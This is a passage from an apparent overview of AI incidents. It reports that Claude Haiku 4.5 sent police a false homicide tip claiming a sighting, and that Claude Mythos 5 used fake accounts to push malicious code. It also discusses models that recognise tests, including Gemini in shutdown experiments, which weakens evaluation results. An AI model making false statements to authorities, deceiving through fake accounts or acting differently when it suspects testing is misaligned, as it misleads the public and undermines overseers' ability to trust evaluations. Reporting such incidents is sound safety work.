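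IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing somebody who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields empty. It seems more likely to have been imitating what people write on tip forms than planning to gain anything. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, asks whether AI failures in general come from the systematic pursuit of unintended goals or from nonsensical actions that further no goal.

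Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in later investigations of the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The shutdown experiments have the same problem, since Gemini often suspected that it was in a simulation. Perfect compliance is therefore weaker evidence of safety in models that can recognise a test.
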